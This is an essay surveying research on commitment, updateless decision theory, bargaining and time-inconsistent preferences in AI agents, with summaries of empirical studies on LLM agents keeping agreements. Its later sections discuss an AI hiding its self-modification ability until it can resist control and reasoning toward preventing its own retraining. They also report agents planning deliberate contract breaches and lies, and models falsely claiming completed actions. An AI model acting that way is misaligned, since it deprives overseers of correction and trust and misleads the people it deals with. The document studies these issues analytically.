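Alice's prior was too narrow, but Demski argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that a broad prior also causes trouble, and used this to defend open-mindedness. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to being in a world run by lizards, who richly reward agents whose policy is to act only on what they have observed. The agent actually lives on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100 as in counterfactual mugging. It will refuse for the sake of the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior contains many strange possibilities like this one, and a UDT agent never stops taking them into account.

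Demski considers the objection that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. He answers with the example of an AI whose designers can't tell which of two priors matches human beliefs, although the AI will be able to find out. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe, the designers will want the AI to learn which is right and then use that one. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a good reason not to freeze a prior today, but it doesn't establish which discoveries should change an agent's prior.

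In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski considers an AI whose prior gives even odds that people value puppies or rainbows. Whichever they value, they want it in every possible world, including worlds where people value the other. If rainbows are slightly easier to make, an AI that follows UDT makes only rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies. Demski proposes that the two hypotheses bargain over the policy, with neither ending up worse off than if the AI had simply acted on what it learned. This rules out making only rainbows, which would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing. Demski admits that the method works badly when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because no policy can then benefit both.

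### Learning or standing firm

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a basic trade-off between learning and holding firm. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who waits to see what the other does will avoid a crash, but anyone who knows this about her can win by going straight. If she instead commits to going straight whatever the other does, she can't be exploited this way, but she will crash if the other driver does the same.

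Soto finds the same trade-off in mathematics. Omega could play counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that doesn't know whether the digit is even has reason to commit to paying. If it first computes the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it loses the benefit of that commitment, but learning mathematics helps it with many other tasks.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything and then decided which facts to use, other agents could exploit that decision, because it would depend on what the agent had learned. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) describe a way for artificial agents to forget credibly, by running in secure hardware that deletes what they have learned and lets others verify the deletion. That could help an agent that knows which facts will hurt it, but Soto points out that agents usually can't foresee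 which situations they will face.

Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments. He said that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. It can know the digit of pi and still pay. Soto accepted that the agent can learn the digit, but said the trade-off is about how much its actions should depend on what it learns. He said that agents with different priors will make this trade-off differently and may clash.

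Yudkowsky had given a fuller answer to commitment races in a discussion of Kokotajlo's post. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless it gets $6. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The agent making the threat then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it gains nothing by committing early. Under this rule, agents who disagree a little about what is fair would sometimes fail to reach a deal, but that is much better than the war in Kokotajlo's example.

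The rule deters only agents that adjust their demands to the response they expect. An agent that has already committed to demanding $6 will keep demanding it, and about one time in six both sides will get nothing. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such commitments. Soto sees no good argument that most of them will, because their commitments may depend on their early beliefs. Soto's doubt remains unanswered, since Yudkowsky has said that he was describing what a solution should look like and could not derive one from first principles.

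### Conditions and delays

An agent can reduce the danger by making its commitment depend on what others commit to. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts from programs that read each other's code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program can cooperate if the other program's code is the same as its own, and otherwise defect. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to another.

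DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to secrets. In one example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. With a conditional commitment, the country can let them in only if its rival has bound itself not to exploit the weak point. They prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. However, many outcomes meet this condition, and the players may still fight over which to choose.

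Adding conditions to a commitment can also undermine its purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its research agenda of April 2026. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same. Each could have promised to withdraw its demand if the two demands clashed. But each might reason that a rival who knew about this promise would demand more, and might therefore choose to make its own demand unconditional.

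A delay before commitments bind would give agents time to notice a clash. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, every commitment to dare stays tentative for one minute. Both drivers commit at almost the same time, but only the later one may make her final decision depend on the earlier driver's. She can choose "I withdraw if the other driver doesn't", which avoids a crash. Both must submit sealed final decisions, since otherwise they would race to end the delay. The scheme fails if agents can make binding commitments elsewhere. It also doesn't force the later driver to choose the cautious option.

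### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents may be able to make conflict less harmful without first agreeing on who should win. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they bargain that leaves none of them worse off and at least one better off, no matter how they would have bargained without it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If both players expect to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5 and will reject a coin toss over who gets to dare, because the toss is worth only 3 on average. They agree instead to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them together. A binding agreement then determines what they actually do and who pays whom.

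| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from a third move, Concede, which player 2 would never choose on her own. It gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. If the slips read "dare, swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both slips read "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

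Every payoff with slips is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. With or without slips, a player should dare only if she thinks the chance of the other daring is below 1/6. If they write on the slips what they would otherwise have done, neither can end up worse off, and each expects to gain unless she is certain of winning 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

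It is hard to say when agents would accept an improvement that makes conflict less damaging, because an agent may then demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to agree only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but it has not settled how to define that condition. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival accepts the improvement, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the rival would refuse. Agents might also insist on different improvements and so recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that agents would choose the same improvement under certain assumptions, including that they commit independently and can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. The Center is now studying how far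 those assumptions can be relaxed.

It also warns that developers or early AIs may rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. One such arrangement is a surrogate goal, which an AI adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the AI originally cared about. If a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI might be unable to adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human can be reached. The Center's researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an AI that puts off every commitment could lose the chance to use one.

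## Does the human self-control analogy hold for artificial agents?

The story of Ulysses rests on four assumptions. He can foresee how his preferences will change. His earlier self, who gives the order, has a better claim to decide than his later self, who hears the Sirens. Something outside him, a rope and a loyal crew, can hold him to the order. And he cannot switch off the wish to steer towards the song.

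These assumptions fit people well enough for a bank to build a product on them. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial of one such product in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers of a bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that stayed locked until a date or balance the customer had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so its only attraction was the lock, but 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers selected for the offer, including those who declined it, than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience when choosing between now and later than between two future dates were especially likely to sign up, as one would expect if they foresaw being tempted.

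### Do their preferences shift predictably?

Researchers have asked language models the same kinds of questions about money and delay, with conflicting results. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and placed the models near the patient end. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates between a third and an eighth of the human rate. Several models in *Artificial Finance* appeared to value a reward more because it came later, which makes little economic sense.

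The shape of a discount curve matters more for self-binding than its steepness, because only some shapes, such as hyperbolic ones, make preferences flip over time. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various larger sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely, and across models the fit improved with size. Models may pick this up from people. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues found that the larger and newer of the 2023–24 models they tested gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and they suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow any orderly discount curve.

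Even if a hyperbolic discount curve fits an agent's choices well, the fit only predicts that the agent's preference will reverse as the rewards get closer. To observe a reversal, an experimenter would have to offer the same agent the same two rewards on Monday and again on Tuesday.

These models' choices also change for reasons other than a reward coming closer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When they set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model picked the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. The strongest models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose sensibly in at least 95% of cases.

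The closest thing to a test of temptation is a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran it 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each simulated minute, the agent could eat the marshmallow for one point or keep waiting, and it got two points if it waited until the end. It ate the marshmallow early in 24.1% of runs, and in about half of those runs it did so at the very start.

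The agents' apparent weakness of will came largely from their instructions. Manakina and colleagues had told many of them that they craved sweets or that they were children. When the researchers removed both the cravings and the ages, nearly all the agents waited. Forcing agents to question themselves before each choice raised the odds of eating in any given minute by 42%.

A sophisticated human saver buys a lock because she can't remove her craving, but someone who deploys this agent can delete the sentence that says it craves sweets.

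### Editing a preference instead of resisting it

More capable agents might also have preferences that reverse over time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that an artificial general intelligence could be perfectly rational in the economic sense and still be time-inconsistent. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without circular preferences and chooses the one it ranks highest. This doesn't require exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937 while stressing that his assumptions were arbitrary. Since almost every other form of discounting produces preference reversals, the paper concludes that an AI whose goals emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent.

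"Almost certainly" is too strong because it relies on an AI being equally likely to end up with any of the many possible discount functions, whereas programmers mostly use the exponential one. Miller and Yampolskiy also point out that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. But an AI could still discount what it buys with the money differently.

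Their most interesting suggestion is about what such an agent could do next. Suppose it divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay in days, so that on Monday it wants to wait for Wednesday's 30 but knows it will take Tuesday's 16 instead. A person in this position needs a locked account. The AI can instead rewrite its discount factor as

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the change. On Monday m is 0, so nothing is different yet. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10. The agent waits.

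The repair works because t falls by one each day while m rises by one. The weight on any particular date therefore never changes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a general result that covers this case. They extend Strotz's theorem to agents whose way of discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. The agent will stick to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a number α(k) such that

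d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every date t from k onwards.

Under this condition, the remaining weights may all scale up or down together as the agent grows older, but their proportions must stay the same. Strotz's theorem is the special case in which the weight depends only on the delay. Weights attached to fixed dates, including the rewritten factor, always meet the condition, whatever their shape.

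Lattimore and Hutter also show how much an inconsistent agent can lose. Their agent cares only about rewards in the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 after one more step, and the reward keeps growing slightly the longer it waits. The agent decides to wait one step, but then waiting again looks better, so it waits forever and collects nothing. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw, although it rarely shows because few games reward delay in this way. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses.

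The rewritten factor removes the conflict between Monday's and Tuesday's preferences by making Monday's prevail. If the agent had made the change on Tuesday, m would have been 0 that day and it would have taken the 16. Schelling worried about which of two rival selves would bind the other first, and being able to edit preferences doesn't settle that. The edit also makes the agent steadily more patient. On the day of the change, delaying an immediate reward by one day halves its value, but ninety-nine days later the same delay reduces it by only about 1%.

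Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might leave its preferences alone and bind itself from outside:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its goals, perhaps as a safeguard.
- It may object to being changed, even when the change would serve its other goals.
- It may still be under human control and want to hide its ability to rewrite itself until it is strong enough to resist.
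- It may be in a hurry. An AI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe could lose some of them for good during even a brief pause.

Relativity is a further complication, since clocks run at different rates for agents moving at different speeds, and m depends on a clock.

An agent that binds itself from outside could take options away from its later self, as a human would. It could also make that self less intelligent or give it worse information. The later self would know that the earlier one was the better judge, and might therefore follow the earlier self's instructions. Verbeek's office worker had a similar reason to trust his earlier decision, but he hadn't damaged his own judgement to create that reason. The method is risky if the later self will face situations that the earlier one couldn't plan for.

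The first reason on the list should worry developers, because locking an AI's goals to keep it safe also blocks the simplest way to fix its inconsistency. The AI then has a motive to control its later self by other means.

So far, people have done the editing of AI models' preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, rather than the model itself, chose to shift Qwen's time preference. They added a vector to its internal activations as it ran, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

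### Who binds whom?

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most agents will try to preserve their goals. An agent whose goals change will probably do less to achieve the old ones, so by its present standards the change is a loss. An agent that rewrites its own discount factor is also trying to serve its present goals, although it looks like a counterexample. Miller and Yampolskiy note that Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a visible dislike of yielding to blackmail so that nobody will try to blackmail it. They treat an inconsistent agent's future selves as other agents whose behaviour it wants to influence in the same way.

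The reasoning behind self-binding makes it difficult to correct an AI after building it. Suppose its developers find a fault in its goals and plan to retrain it next week. The AI can foresee that it will then want something else, which is worse by its present standards. It therefore has the same reason to prevent the retraining that Ulysses had to be tied to the mast before he reached the Sirens. Making the AI's discounting consistent doesn't help, because a consistent agent has just as much reason to protect its goals.

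This argument doesn't always apply to people. Mark, the boy who expects to like girls when he is older, has no reason to bind himself, because his later judgement may be as good as his present one or better. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent can't reason this way. On their account, an agent willing to let its future preferences decide would already have those preferences, so there would be no conflict. Mark can defer to his later judgement because he cares about what is good for him and knows he could be wrong about it. To do the same, an AI would need a goal it knew it could be wrong about, such as doing what its developers would want if they understood the situation better. It could then treat a correction as evidence about what its goal requires, but only if it trusted the people making the correction.

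Developers also bind AI models by training them to refuse certain requests however a user argues, and one could describe these limits as commitments that the model has made. Elster similarly described constitutions in *Ulysses and the Sirens* as a way for a society to bind itself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he conceded that constitution-makers mostly try to bind other people, including their opponents and later generations. He also doubted whether a society could bind itself as Ulysses did, because almost nothing outside the society could enforce the constraint.

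Trained limits are even harder to describe as self-binding. Developers place them on the model and its users, whereas the people who write a constitution usually have to live under it. No earlier version of the model asked for the limits, and before training no agent with settled preferences existed to ask. The finished model may endorse its limits, but this is weak evidence of consent, since the same training shaped its opinion. The developers have not bound themselves either, because they can remove the limits by retraining the model unless a regulator or a contract stops them.

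Limits that developers impose on a model are more like laws, or the rules that parents set for a child. There may be very good reasons for them, but those reasons have to come from the risks involved and the developers' judgement, because the model never made a choice like the one that gives Ulysses's crew the authority to ignore his pleas.

### Do agents keep their word?

The remaining assumption in the Ulysses story is that something outside him can hold him. Language-model agents can also use outside constraints, because they now make agreements with one another. Researchers have begun to measure how well the agents keep these agreements.

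Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts. A customer paid in instalments and a supplier delivered meals over eleven simulated weeks, with no court to enforce the terms. The full experiment included 4,860 games on 180 contracts. When the other side was a program that honoured the contract as long as its partner did, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after the last delivery.

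A customer who has already received everything has no more reason to pay than the freed prisoner in Schelling's kidnapping example has to stay silent. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, against 55.6% of the suppliers'. Easier contracts did not make the models more reliable. Sajja and colleagues had told the models to maximize their own gains. When they added an instruction not to break the contract first, or a reminder that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. An instruction alone doesn't usually get weak-willed smokers to quit, so these agents seem to have been pursuing the goal they were given, and they needed an incentive or a different goal more than willpower.

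Someone who gives in to temptation plans to keep her word and changes her mind later, whereas a liar plans the breach from the start. Recording each agent's private plan before it announces or acts separates the two more directly. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds. In each round, an agent first wrote down privately what it intended to do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, heard the others' and acted.

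Most of the breaches were planned. In the games where breaches were most common, more than 90% of them already appeared in the private plan. The breach rate depended heavily on the game, ranging from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. Some breaches did no harm. When the agents had to split a restaurant bill, the Llama agents announced they would order the expensive meal, but nearly all ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off.

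GPT-5.2 was the exception, planning only 4.5% of its breaches in a game where everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice. This pattern most resembles temptation, but the agents acted after hearing the others' announcements. An agent that decides not to make the sacrifice because another has offered to is responding to new information, so its change of mind need not be time inconsistency. Private plans are also only text that the model produces, and may not reveal what drives its choice.

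*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of single-round games, found that nine leading models departed from their announced actions in about 56.6% of cases. Most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models may not have regarded the promises as their own.

Outside enforcement helps artificial agents much as it helps people. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 80 small game boards, where two players often needed each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Players could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they broke an average of 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.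 When players could instead negotiate a contract that a program enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal 79% of the time with a contract written as code, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn. Agents with the ordinary-language contract traded less, often because they assumed the contract already covered what they needed.

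Other broken promises come from a lack of ability. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. In one condition the model had no tools and could not act until the user wrote again. Four small open models still promised to do something later, or said they had already done it, in 45.9% of replies. Telling them how their software worked cut this to 25.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, though it also graded the replies. Neither precommitment nor a stronger will would help here, because the agent can't do what it promised.

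Agents can also lose track of a plan. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code stored the plan and presented it to the model at each step. The agent never abandoned its plan with this record, while the measured abandonment rate without it was 100%. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game with three runs per condition, one of which gave no usable figure. The agent also didn't complete a single level in any of the project's 52 runs.

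The word "abandonment" is also misleading. After removing the record, Arjmandi compared the agent's moves with the plan that the complete system would have made. The agent never saw that plan, so it hadn't been tempted away from anything. Ulysses remembers his order while he strains against the rope, but this agent lacked the information it needed to know where it was going.
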